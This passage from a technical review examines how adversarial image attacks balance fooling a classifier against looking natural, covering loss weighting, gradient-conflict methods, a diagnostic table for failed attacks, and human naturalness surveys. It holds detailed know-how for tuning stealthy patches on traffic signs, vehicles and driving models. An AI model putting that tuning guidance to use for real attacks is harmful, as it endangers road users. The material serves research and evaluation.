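Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, do this for two attack goals. They optimise one faint pattern for all the frames of a driving video, so that a driving model makes errors in both steering and speed. Each goal i has a loss Lᵢ and a weight aᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. At every step, the algorithm compares the size of each weighted gradient,

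Nᵢ = aᵢ · ‖∇Lᵢ‖

with the target N̄ · qᵢ^γ. Here N̄ is the average of the two sizes. To get qᵢ, the algorithm divides each loss by its starting value and then divides the result by the average for both goals, so a goal that is making slow progress has a qᵢ above 1. The algorithm then adjusts each weight to bring Nᵢ closer to its target.

Suppose the steering gradient has size 4 and the speed gradient has size 1. If both losses are falling at the same rate, the weights move towards 0.2 for steering and 0.8 for speed, which makes the weighted gradients equal. Now suppose the steering loss has fallen to 80% of its starting value and the speed loss hasn't fallen at all. Zhang and colleagues set γ to 10, which makes the scheme react strongly to small differences in progress. The target for the weighted speed gradient becomes about nine times (1.25¹⁰) the target for the weighted steering gradient.

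Adjusting the weights during the attack did significantly better than equal weights in most cases. A fixed limit of 2 or 5 brightness levels per pixel controlled how visible the adversarial pattern was, so visibility was not one of the weighted terms.

The scheme would need changes to work for a content or distance term. Both are zero for the original picture, so the formula can't divide by their starting values, and both have to rise for the attack to succeed. The formula could handle a style term, which usually falls during the attack, but equal progress is an odd goal for an attacker who wants the classifier term to have no effect once the label is wrong.

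*The Outline of Deception* (2025) automates part of the balance between appearance terms for patches on traffic signs. Its objective is

L_adv + λ₁ · L_colour + g(ΔE) · λ₂ · L_texture

where g depends on the colour difference ΔE. The attack matches the overall colour first, and the texture term refines the details once the colours are close. The gate g changes the timing, but λ₁ and λ₂ remain constants that someone has to choose. The two weights in the loss that Nafi and colleagues use for DASH are constants too.

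### Several losses and a set of images

An attacker can avoid choosing between classifier terms by optimising several images together, so that different images serve different terms. *MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) does this with eight terms, including cross-entropy, the logit margin and DLR, each written so that higher is better for the attacker. It takes the highest value that any image in the set achieves on each term, then maximises the lowest of these eight values.

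With two terms, image A might score 5 and 1 while image B scores 2 and 4. The best scores on the two terms are 5 and 4, and the set's score is the lower of these, 4. Alone, A would score 1 and B would score 2. Guo and colleagues replace the maximum and minimum with smooth approximations so that the optimiser gets usable gradients.

The paper calls the method parameter-free because all eight terms have equal weight. But equal weights don't give the terms equal influence when their scales differ. One term, as printed, sums exp(10pᵢ / p_max) over all classes, where p_max is the highest probability. The top class alone contributes e¹⁰, so this term is always above 22,000, while another can never exceed 1. Unless the code rescales the terms, the smaller term has practically no influence.

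On all 17 classifiers, the success rate of a set of five images was within 0.2 percentage points of that of eight separate attacks with one term each. On CIFAR-10, a single image optimised for all eight terms came within 0.8 points of the best of 40 attacks per picture. The terms apparently conflict very little. About 60% of the images that mattered most in the sets scored well on all eight.

The choice of terms had a larger effect than their number. On three large CIFAR-10 classifiers, a single image optimised for three well-chosen terms did about as well as the full method. The same attack with cross-entropy, the margin and DLR was 2.3 to 2.8 points weaker. All these tests limited the change to 8/255 or 4/255 per pixel, so, as in UniAda, the objective had no term for appearance.

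### Removing the conflicting part of a gradient

Two gradients conflict when a step that lowers one term raises the other, which happens when their inner product is negative. A method called PCGrad removes the part of each gradient that works against the other. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) gives the rule as

g₁ ← g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) · g₂

and the same rule with the roles exchanged applies to g₂.

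For example, in a two-pixel image, the classifier term might have the gradient (−1, 1) and the appearance term (4, 0). Their plain sum is (3, 1). A small step against it lowers the appearance term but raises the classifier term, which weakens the attack. The inner product of the two gradients is negative (−4), so the rule changes them to (0, 1) and (2, 2). A small step against their new sum, (2, 3), lowers both terms.

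The larger gradient still has more influence. In this example, the appearance term falls almost three times as fast as the classifier term, relative to the length of each term's gradient. *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026) analyses this bias and removes it by rescaling both projected gradients to the same length before adding them. The two terms then fall equally fast by this measure.

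The guarantee that both terms fall holds only for two gradients, so it would not cover AdvCam's four terms. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) points out that with three or more gradients, correcting a gradient against one term can create a new conflict with another. A single pass through the terms may therefore leave a direction that still makes one of them worse.

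In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) measured how removing conflicts between gradients affects an attack. They optimised a patch against a model that controls a simulated robot and computes each movement in ten denoising steps. Each step under attack adds its own loss. The gradients for the first and last steps point in partly opposite directions, so they partly cancel when added.

| Denoising steps attacked | Success with summed gradients | Success with conflicts removed |
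|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 100% |
| 5 | 77% | 100% |
| 10 | 14.9% | 30.9% |

The gains are large, but all the conflicts are between attack goals. The objective contained no appearance term, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would handle a conflict between fooling the model and looking natural. Tae and Lee also found that attacking only the first denoising step was simpler, took less computation and succeeded 99.8% of the time in their main tests. An attacker who needs a natural image can't drop the appearance terms the way this simpler attack drops the later steps.

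In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine gradients from several detectors to design vehicle camouflage. They argue that simply discarding the conflicting parts of the gradients loses information about what fools each detector, so their method projects the gradients and then realigns them. They also choose detectors whose gradients are neither too similar nor too opposed. *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats* (2026) suggests that when very different models require conflicting pixel changes, projection may be unable to resolve the conflict and may produce a poor compromise.

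The attack and appearance terms can conflict in this way. With a squared L2 distance, the first step moves the picture directly against the classifier gradient. If the classifier gradient has barely changed after that step, the distance gradient points in almost exactly the opposite direction. The projection then removes almost all of both gradients, and the picture stops changing, possibly long before the label flips. The guarantee for two gradients excludes this case. ALMA would raise its multiplier here, because the label is still correct.

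*Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Defense* (2025) contains the closest existing test of attack against appearance. Its method alters photographs of faces to disrupt deepfake software, using three similarity losses: squared pixel error, SSIM and a comparison of low-frequency content. These losses can conflict even though all three concern appearance, and the conflicts can also weaken the disruption. The method projects the gradients whenever their inner product is zero or negative. Two hand-set weights still control how much each gradient contributes.

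### Choosing the thresholds

A multiplier can enforce a condition, but someone has to choose it. For ALMA the choice is easy because the label changes where h crosses zero, though this is true only for the network that the attacker optimises against. If the picture has to fool a separately trained copy, as in AdvCam's grey-box tests, or still work after being printed and photographed, it needs a margin beyond the boundary. The attacker must choose the size of that margin, as with κ.

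The attack could also reverse the conditions, maximising the classifier's error while a multiplier keeps LPIPS below a limit. This limit has a clearer meaning than the weight it replaces and doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, but choosing it still requires knowing what viewers notice.

A limit on style loss is harder to set, because the scale of a Gram loss changes with the reference picture. In the earlier example with one channel and one position, one reference had an activation of 2 and another had 12. If a multiplier keeps the style loss at or below 1, the altered picture's activation can stop at 1.73 with the weaker reference, about 13% short, but has to reach 11.96 with the stronger one, less than half a percent short. The multiplier would enforce the limit in both cases, even if the result didn't look like rust.

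## What badly chosen weights do: visible artefacts and failed attacks

The weights can be badly balanced whether a person, a search or a multiplier sets them. Each kind of imbalance tends to produce its own visible artefact, but the artefact alone doesn't prove that the weights are wrong, because a vanished gradient or a programming error can produce a very similar image.

### Too much classifier weight

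When λ is too large, the appearance terms barely affect the picture. Against an ordinary classifier, this usually produces noise. If the classifier has been trained to resist attacks, or if a generator makes the picture, parts of objects from the target class can appear instead. The classifier normally changes its label, often with much more confidence than the attacker needs. Longer optimisation can have a similar effect. In *BadPatch* (2024), further rounds made a printed patch stronger but less natural.

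In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of pushing a diffusion model too strongly towards the wrong class. One of their controls, μ, steers the model towards a caption that names both the true class and the target class.

| μ | Success on ResNet-50 (used to make the pictures) | Average success on nine classifiers | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2% | 52.1% | 67.7 |
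| 0.2 | 96.9% | 56.8% | 66.5 |
| 0.4 | 98.5% | 65.1% | 63.4 |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 69.5% | 61.7 |

At high values, some pictures showed both objects and others showed only the target, even though the highest value scored best in every column. If the generator was supposed to draw a tiger and drew toilet paper, the label "toilet paper" is correct, but the test counts the picture as a success. FID doesn't detect this fault either, because a clear picture of the wrong object still looks natural. Collins and colleagues chose 0.2 after looking at the pictures.

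The other control, s, multiplies the classifier's gradient. Raising its starting value from 20 to 200 increased the attack's success rate on ResNet-50 from 38% to 96% but worsened FID from 233.5 to 319.0, whereas FID did not reflect the damage from μ. The FID scores are so high partly because each setting had only 50 pictures.

### Too much style, content or distance

If the style term has too much weight, the reference texture covers the object. On a street sign, for example, rust spreads over the lettering until nobody can read it. Duan and colleagues warn that the style loss alone can leave the content looking very different from the original. The classifier may still return the correct label, because the style gradient has overwritten the pattern that would have fooled it. If it returns a wrong label but people can't read the sign either, the image isn't adversarial.

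*The Outline of Deception* argues that texture losses can dominate the gradients early in training because they have many dimensions and large values. A weight high enough to give a good texture at the end may therefore prevent the attack from getting started. In addition to the colour gate, the method multiplies the weight on its Gram loss by t/600 during the first 600 training steps, where t is the step number. The reasoning is plausible, but the paper's ablation varies the patch width and includes no version without this warm-up.

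Too much weight on the content or distance term leaves the image almost unchanged, and the classifier still labels it correctly. Because the image has no visible artefacts, a researcher can easily conclude that the classifier is robust when the weight is at fault.

In a milder case, the picture fools the model but lies so close to the decision boundary that saving the file undoes the attack. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, observed this in an older attack that starts from a picture of another class and moves along the boundary towards the original. With 360 queries to ResNet-50 per picture, the network labelled 37.9% of the saved pictures correctly. With 7,200 queries, the pictures were closer to the originals, but the network labelled 45.2% correctly, because rounding to whole brightness levels returned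 many of them to the correct label. That attack has no weight to set, but giving a distance term too much weight would carry the same risk.

*Prompt-Guided Environmentally Consistent Adversarial Patch* (2024) reports a milder effect. Its objective has two weights, β and γ, on losses that keep a patch natural. Higher values gave more natural patches but weaker attacks, and the results levelled off at around β = 10 with γ = 0.25 and β = 5 with γ = 0.1. The paper uses the lower pair. The test changed both weights together, so it doesn't show which one weakened the attack.

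### Too much or too little smoothness

Giving the smoothness term too much weight can erase the pattern that fooled the model, while giving it too little leaves speckle that a camera fails to capture. The camera blurs fine detail, and Guesmi and colleagues write that sampling noise can also keep it from capturing extreme differences between neighbouring pixels.

*CBA* (2023) tested both faults physically, using patches meant to hide aircraft from the SSD detector. It compared total variation weights of 0, 0.15, 1.5, 15 and 150 in a scaled-down scene with 18 aircraft. With too little smoothness, the patches could be much less effective in the photograph than in the digital file. With too much, the pattern became too simple to work well. The paper settles on 1.5. The vehicle study by Liu and colleagues lacked this kind of physical comparison. However, *CBA* covers only one detector, and because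 the nonzero weights are tenfold apart, the best value could lie some way from 1.5.

More smoothness doesn't always weaken an attack, even before printing. In *Patch of Invisibility* (2023), a higher weight on total variation improved a black-box attack on the detector Tiny-YOLOv3. The original weight may have been too low. Smooth patterns may also be easier to find without gradients.

### Telling a bad weight from another fault

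A quick test is to drop every appearance term and run the classifier term alone in the same region. If the attack still fails, changing the weights is unlikely to help, and the next step is to remove the mask and any limit on the change. As Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) point out in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, a solution must then exist, because the attacker can use any picture, including a real photograph of another class. An attack that succeeds only without the mask probably had too small a region, while one that still fails has a problem in its gradient or loss.

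Pintor and colleagues turned this test and five others into automatic checks:

- The gradient is zero, or the software can't compute it. Saturation and rounding are common causes.
- The loss varies by 10% or more on average under 100 tiny random changes to the picture, so a single gradient is unreliable. Averaging over several copies helps.
- The last picture in the run fails although an earlier one succeeded. Pintor and colleagues found that the four most-used Python attack libraries made this mistake in a standard attack.
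- The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total fall in the loss, so the run needs more steps or a different step size.
- The picture fools the network that the attacker optimised against but not the intended target.

They add that an attack which passes every check may still be weaker than some other attack.

None of these checks measures the balance between terms. To measure it, the attacker has to log at regular steps the value of each term, the size of its weighted gradient inside the mask, and the margin. The gradient sizes are most useful early in the run. If the style term's gradient starts a hundred times larger than the classifier term's, the classifier term barely affects the direction of the first steps.

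The same comparison of gradient sizes can mislead at the end of a run. Where the optimiser settles, the weighted gradient of the classifier term is equal and opposite to the combined weighted gradient of the appearance terms, whatever λ is. In the earlier one-variable case, d² + c · max(0, 2 − 4d), a weight of 0.1 settles at d = 0.2. The two gradients there are +0.4 and −0.4, so they balance even though the attack has failed. The margin reveals the failure because it shows that the correct label is still 1.2 logits ahead.

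How the logged gradient changes during a run also depends on the loss. In Collins and colleagues' runs, the classifier gradient fell smoothly to zero when s was high enough and failed to settle when s was too low. They used the log-probability of the target, which flattens out after the attack succeeds. AdvCam's targeted term doesn't flatten out, so a gradient that stays large would be normal with that loss.

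After logging, the attacker can change one weight at a time by factors of ten, keeping the starting picture and random numbers the same. If the fault grows and shrinks with the weight, the weight is probably responsible, but if a hundredfold change makes no difference, the cause is probably elsewhere. Removing a term completely is a cruder test, and it can hide that term's effect when another term does similar work. For example, a distance term may keep the picture close to the original after the content term is removed.

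Too large a weight and too large a step size can both push the image far past the decision boundary. Rerunning the attack with a tenth of the step size and ten times as many steps can show which is responsible. The overshoot should mostly disappear if the step size caused it, but remain if the weight did, because the weight puts the minimum of the loss in the wrong place.

The parts of the classifier term can also be imbalanced, and λ can't correct this because it scales them all equally. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes this for the logit margin, which has one part that raises a wrong logit and another that lowers the correct one. In the paper's toy example, the gradients of the two parts point in opposite directions and the one for the correct logit is much larger, so the attack follows it to a point where the label is still correct. Logging the two logit gradients separately shows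 whether one dominates. If one does, the remedy is to try a different classifier loss or to optimise the weaker part first.

| Sign | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Noise or parts of the target class, with very high confidence | Classifier weight too high | Divide λ by 10 |
| Texture covers the lettering | Style weight too high | Set λ to 0 and see whether the lettering still disappears |
| Almost no change, correct label | Content or distance weight too high | Divide that weight by 10 |
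| Almost no change, classifier gradient near zero | Saturation or rounding | Switch to the logit margin |
| Large flat areas, correct label | Smoothness weight too high | Remove the smoothness term |
| Speckle that works in the file but not in photographs | Smoothness weight too low | Multiply it by 10 and photograph the result again |
| Classifier term alone succeeds only without the mask | Region too small | Enlarge or move the region |
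| Terms jump up and down between steps | Step too large | Use a tenth of the step size and ten times the steps |
| Success on one network only | Overfitting to that network | Log the margin on a second network during the run |

### A patch generator with its losses removed

*Seeing Isn't Believing*, published in 2025, contains an ablation that tries every combination of the three losses its patch generator uses. The attack loss is cross-entropy towards the target label. As described earlier, the patch consistency loss keeps the patch's pixels close to those of a starting picture, the seed patch, and the perceptual loss does the same for its deep features. The target model was apparently the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The figures below are for patches placed at the point that most influences the target class score, which the software located with Grad-CAM, a method that maps which areas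 of a picture matter to a classifier.

| Losses | Any wrong label | Target label | Appearance, in the paper's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 73.84% | 71.55% | Not reliably realistic |
| Patch consistency | 42.26% | 18.14% | Realistic |
| Perceptual | 47.93% | 21.57% | Realistic |
| Attack + patch consistency | 75.73% | 74.11% | Not described |
| Attack + perceptual | 74.92% | 75.21% | Not described |
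| Patch consistency + perceptual | 55.67% | 29.08% | Not described |
| All three | 99.99% | 99.98% | Realistic |

The paper counts a patch as realistic if at least eight of ten people say it blends into the scene, but it gives no ratings for the separate combinations. There is therefore much less evidence on visual quality than on attack success.

The success figures also need care, because the paper's formula counts as successes the 22.1% of pictures that the classifier already mislabelled without a patch. The target-label column is more reliable, although its figure in the fifth row is higher than the share of pictures given any wrong label, which should be practically impossible.

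Without the attack loss, the objective does not include the target label. The classifier still predicted that label for 18% to 29% of the pictures, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance with 1,000 classes. The seed patch probably already resembled the target class. If so, a person might also see the target object in the patch.

The jump in the last row is harder to explain. Appearance losses restrict the generator, so training on the attack loss alone could in principle have produced the same patch as training on all three. It reached only 71.55%, which suggests that the training got stuck or fitted its training pictures too closely. The extra losses may have made training more stable. But either one alone added less than four percentage points and both together added 28, so repeated runs would be needed to confirm the effect. Another table in the paper also gives much lower target-label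 rates for what seems to be the same full method, 53.88% for central patches and 57.91% for random positions, compared with 99.88% and 97.91% in the ablation. The ablation supports two fairly modest conclusions, that the attack loss is necessary for reliable control of the label and that appearance losses don't have to weaken an attack. It doesn't show which weights are best, because it only switches terms on and off.

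The near-perfect score is best read as a white-box result, although the paper calls the attack black-box. The loss contains the target model's probability, so training a generator on it by gradient descent requires gradients through that model.

A near-perfect attack score on one model doesn't carry over to other models. On photographs of cats and dogs, Collins and colleagues ran a standard pixel attack against ResNet-50, and it succeeded on every picture. ResNet-152 mislabelled 10.3% of the same pictures after the attack, compared with 8.6% before, and a vision transformer's error rate stayed at 3.8%. A digital score also doesn't show whether an attack works when printed, and *Seeing Isn't Believing* has no printed patches. In *The Outline of Deception*, printed signs fooled the network used to make them 78.3% of the time and three other networks 43.3% to 51.7% of the time. When several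 sets of weights all score at or near 100%, a harder test is needed to compare them.

### Must stealth and strength conflict?

Within one objective, the conflict is real, and a short proof shows why. Let A be the total of the appearance terms and F the classifier term. Picture 1 is the exact minimum for a weight λ₁, and picture 2 is the exact minimum for a larger weight λ₂. Neither picture can beat the other at the other's own weight, so

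A₁ + λ₁F₁ ≤ A₂ + λ₁F₂

A₂ + λ₂F₂ ≤ A₁ + λ₂F₁

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives F₂ ≤ F₁, and the top line then gives A₁ ≤ A₂. So raising λ never weakens the attack or improves the appearance, as these terms measure them.

The proof assumes a perfect optimiser and keeps the region, the style image and the losses fixed. Changing any of these can improve both the attack and the image's appearance. In the one-variable case, the wrong label gained 4 logits per unit of change and the label flipped at d = 0.5. If a better region doubles that gain to 8, the label flips at d = 0.25, which is half the change.

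With the patch generator, a 64 by 64 pixel patch in the centre of the picture made ResNet-50 produce the target label 39.49% of the time. A patch with a quarter of that area, placed at the Grad-CAM peak, did so 93.79% of the time. The paper's tables disagree, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is very large. Enlarging the region involved a trade-off in *The Outline of Deception*, where a wider ring around a traffic sign fooled the classifier more often but also hid more of the sign.

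The choice of reference picture can also help. Guesmi and colleagues' dog patch was far stronger than their cat patch under the same losses. The choice of classifier loss can help too. On handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner's logit margin and cross-entropy both succeeded every time, but the logit margin did so with about a fifth less distortion.

A better search can also improve both attack success and image quality. Chen and colleagues' 2026 attack alters a diffusion model's latent during the last five denoising steps, guided by the target model's output probabilities. With up to 720 queries per picture, it cut average accuracy on eleven classifiers to 12.1%, with an FID of 59.6. The strongest attack that relied on other networks cut accuracy to 17.7%, with an FID of 72.0. Unaltered photographs have an FID of 57.8. In a separate test on two classifiers, raising the number of queries per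 step from 30 to 240 cut accuracy from 53.9% to 7.4%, and FID never went above 60.8. This fits the proof, because a poor search stops short of the minimum and leaves room to lower both accuracy and FID.

Chen and colleagues also tried two ways of steering the generator. Pulling it towards the second-ranked class lowered accuracy by up to 15.3 percentage points but raised FID by 2.1 to 9.3. Searching for a small change to the caption's internal representation lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 24.6 points and raised FID by at most 0.7. But that search needed about twice as many queries. With a similar number, the plain attack did better for three of the six search methods and worse for the other three. Both ways of steering also changed the pictures considerably, which FID doesn't measure. On ResNet-50, the structural similarity to the original was only about 0.68 with the caption search and 0.66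 with the pull towards another class.

Testing whether a new method escapes the trade-off requires comparing attacks at equal strength. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) comes close to such a comparison, using images from laser scanners. Raising the guidance scale further reduced the performance of a network that labels every part of the scene, but also made the images less realistic. At a scale of 10, the network's performance fell by 64.2%. A one-step pixel attack caused a similar fall, 63.2%, but moved the images much further from real data.

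## Whether people find the images natural

Software computes scores such as FID, but only a survey can establish whether people find the images natural, and few researchers run one. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reviewed 48 papers on physical attacks. Of the 20 that presented their attack as natural or hard to notice, 11 offered no experiment to support the claim and only five included a survey.

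### Recognisable, natural or unaltered

Some of the existing surveys test whether people still recognise the object, some whether the picture looks natural to them, and some whether they can tell that somebody altered it. The answers can differ for the same picture. A stop sign with a convincing patch of rust is recognisable and looks natural, but anyone who sees it next to the clean sign will notice the change. An unaltered photograph taken under yellow indoor light can also look unnatural.

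How natural an adversarial image must look depends on the attacker's situation. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. Viewers who want to watch the fight don't mind odd cropping or an added border, so the picture only has to stay recognisable. In other cases the input has to look real, but nobody has an original to compare it with. A distance term then restricts the attacker without making the image less suspicious.

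In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people sorted pictures covered with geometric masks into ten classes, with no time limit. They were right more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty, so the pictures were valid adversarial images. The test measured only recognition, so it doesn't show whether the masks looked natural.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a study in which 121 participants judged what each sign was and, separately, whether it looked like something from daily life. One older attack produced signs with the word "STOP" on them, and 68% of participants took these for stop signs. A detector that reports a stop sign there has hardly been fooled, because most people see one too. The paper's own attack adds elements such as pandas, which make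 the signs look like street art. Of the participants, 41% thought its images were likely to appear in daily life, about three times the share for the older attacks.

People's answers about whether a picture has been altered depend on how researchers ask the question. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning saw a clean picture beside one with an adversarial patch. They could pick either picture as the altered one, or say that both looked clean or both looked altered. They identified an ordinary patch 94.5% of the time, but a patch designed to be hard to see only 4.2% of the time.

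*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes a test in which ten people saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, and had to select the 20 that looked most altered. They selected 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to choose half of the pictures, the average would be 50% however visible the changes were. The 30% figures show that those two attacks were less conspicuous than the other two, but they aren't detection rates. In a separate test with clean pictures mixed in, people flagged 42% of the altered pictures when each pixel could change by up to 16 levels, and 27.4% when the limit was 8. They also made more mistakes on the clean pictures at the lower limit.

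### AdvCam's survey

Duan and colleagues recruited 130 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label pictures as either "natural and realistic" or "not natural or realistic". The pictures came from AdvCam, PGD (the standard pixel attack, here with a limit of 16/255) and an attack that places a round patch on the object. Participants saw the pictures one at a time in random order and made 1,953 choices in total.

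| Attack | Judged natural | Pictures in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| AdvCam | 80.7% ± 1.53 | 122 |
| PGD | 77.3% ± 1.53 | 132 |
| Patch | 19.0% ± 1.68 | 101 |

The patches clearly did worst. AdvCam and PGD differ by only 3.4 percentage points, and whether that gap is meaningful depends on the ± figures, which the paper doesn't define. They almost exactly match the standard errors expected if the choices were split in proportion to the number of pictures. If they are standard errors, the standard error of the difference is √(1.53² + 1.53²), or about 2.16 points, and the gap is about 1.6 times that, which chance could easily produce. A 95% interval for AdvCam's advantage runs from about −0.8 to 7.6 points, and the true interval is probably wider, because each person made about 15 choices and one person's choices tend to resemble each other. Duan and colleagues conclude only that AdvCam is as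 stealthy as PGD, which is fair.

Each attack began with the same 150 photographs. Duan and colleagues reasonably removed the failures before the survey, but this left the three sets with different photographs. AdvCam had failed on 28 photographs at every λ up to 10,000, and those might well have looked worse than the rest. Using only the photographs on which all three attacks succeeded would have been fairer.

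A bigger problem is that the paper reports no ratings for unaltered photographs. If people call 82% of ordinary ImageNet photographs natural, AdvCam's 80.7% is almost as good, but if they call 97% natural, the attack makes about one picture in six look unnatural. The survey also used an easy case, with the style taken from another photograph of the same kind of object. It did not include rust, snow or the printed patterns.

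### A test against real photographs

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested whether altered pictures pass as unaltered, and included the baseline that AdvCam's survey lacks. The 346 participants first had to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 real photographs and 50 adversarial images, one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Six further pictures served as attention checks.

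Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data show that the average ratings of real and altered pictures lie within 0.2 points of each other. They chose it over the usual test for a difference because a small or poorly run survey will often miss a real difference, so finding none doesn't prove that the two groups are the same. They based the margin on simulations with random groups of 50 participants, in which the average rating of the real photographs varied by up to about 0.2 points.

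They tested three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models, and all six failed. The diffusion attacks include two mentioned earlier, DiffAttack and the method by Zhang, Zhang and Wischik that fine-tunes a generator on the original, which the table calls AdvPP.

| Attack | Type | Success on target model | Altered pictures | Real pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
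| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

Failing an equivalence test doesn't by itself prove that people can see a difference, but the smallest gap here is more than five times the test's margin.

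Participants rated the real photographs lower in the AdvPP and ACA studies than in the other four. They also took longer, about 23 minutes on average compared with 18 to 19 in the other studies. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that the less obvious changes made people doubt the real photographs too. Ratings of altered pictures are therefore hard to interpret without ratings of real ones from the same participants.

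The faults differed by attack. SemanticAdv, which shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, tended to leave a slight grey cast. cAdv added distinct patches of colour, and Natural Color Fool often covered the whole picture in strong colour, such as a red tint on a picture of a green lizard. DiffAttack mostly altered edges in the background, but it also damaged written text and made some textures unrealistically smooth. AdvPP sharpened edges slightly and deformed parts of the background. ACA effectively produced new pictures, with an abstract main object and little detail behind it.

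Among the six attacks that Fazlija and colleagues compare, those with higher success rates tend to have lower ratings for how real their pictures look. The two best-rated attacks have the lowest success rates, and the worst-rated one has the highest. The rank correlation between success rate and rating is about −0.83. Fazlija and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the two don't correlate. Six attacks are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern looks like the familiar trade-off between success and realism.

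A seventh study also fits this pattern. Its attack optimises images against a group of networks other than the target model and stops at the smallest change that fools a separate group. The resulting images averaged −0.52, against 0.49 for real ones, so the attack failed the equivalence test too. It fooled the target model on only 3.6% of the photographs.

### How far the result carries

The target model was a ResNet-50 trained to resist small pixel changes. Fazlija and colleagues chose it to make the test demanding, and they acknowledge that it may have forced the attacks to change the images more visibly than an ordinary network would. The choice of photographs probably made the changes more visible too, because they were among those the model classified correctly with the highest confidence.

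As a check, Fazlija and colleagues ran the finished pictures through four ordinary classifiers. How real a picture looked had almost no relation to how many of the classifiers it fooled, with correlations between −0.16 and 0.08. They take this as a sign that their findings aren't specific to one target. But all of these pictures were made against the robust network, so the check can't show how pictures made against an ordinary network would look.

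In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) made adversarial images with ordinary networks and asked eight people whether each picture was original or modified.

| Pictures | Judged original |
|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 91.5% |
| DiffAttack | 57.0% |
| GI-FGSM (pixel attack) | 19.2% |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 19.0% |
| P2FA (pixel attack) | 11.5% |

The eight participants judged DiffAttack's images natural more than half the time. That is hard to reconcile with the images' average score of −1.39 in the larger study, so the robust target probably did make them worse there. The images still scored 34.5 points below unaltered photographs, which suggests that an easier target narrows the gap but doesn't close it, though eight people provide limited evidence.

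Shaar and colleagues' own attack adjusts the latent of an image generator, which makes broad, smooth changes with little speckle. People noticed these changes about as often as those made by GI-FGSM, so removing fine noise isn't enough to hide a change.

The pixel attacks also did far worse here than PGD did in AdvCam's survey, where people called 77.3% of the PGD images natural and realistic. The two studies used different attacks, participants and questions. People may call a slightly grainy photograph natural if they aren't asked whether someone has tampered with it.

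Fazlija and colleagues' participants knew from the start to look for modified images, unlike a driver passing a sign. Their task was titled "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and the instructions showed them what recolouring, noise and sharpened edges look like.

They also didn't test any attack that uses a Gram-matrix style term, so we can't tell from their results whether people would find a rusty sign made by AdvCam natural. It might pass because real signs rust, or it might fail because the rust has the wrong grain or stops at the edge of the mask.

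### Physical attacks

The best evidence comparing AdvCam with a proper baseline comes from Li and colleagues. They used a driving simulator to render cars with five physical attacks, including AdvCam, as well as an unaltered car and one with ordinary decorative paint. They varied the background, light, angle and distance, which gave 2,688 pictures. Their 126 participants looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds and rated its naturalness from 1 to 5.

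The unaltered cars averaged 3.93, so even they didn't look entirely natural in a simulator. The most natural attack, MeshAdv, averaged 2.77, and AdvCam scored lower. Li and colleagues had to reproduce AdvCam with a Pikachu picture similar to the original, and they wrapped it around a car, so they didn't directly test stains on a stop sign.

Replacing Pikachu with a cat, the most natural of the ten pictures Li and colleagues tried, raised AdvCam's rating by 6.01%. Changing only the viewing conditions had a larger effect, improving ratings by up to 34.73%. Attacks looked more natural from further away and in brighter light. The conditions could also change which attack looked more natural. Another attack, UPC, was rated above AdvCam overall, but AdvCam was rated higher at a distance of 10 metres and from some angles. Showing an attack from one well-chosen viewpoint can therefore give a misleading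 impression, and Li and colleagues recommend reporting results from several viewpoints.

Li and colleagues also tracked where people looked. People rated images as less natural when their gaze was more concentrated or stayed more on the vehicle. They suggest designing patterns that draw the eye elsewhere, but the finding is a correlation, and people may stare at whatever already looks strange.

Simulated damage to traffic signs did better in *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025). Thirty-two people rated real signs and three kinds of adversarial sign from 1 to 5, and the worn signs scored close to the real ones. Like AdvCam's rust and stains, wear could have an ordinary cause. The paper's significance test shows that ratings differed between the methods, but not that worn signs and real signs are equivalent, which would take a test like the one Fazlija and colleagues used.

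### Automatic measures against human ratings

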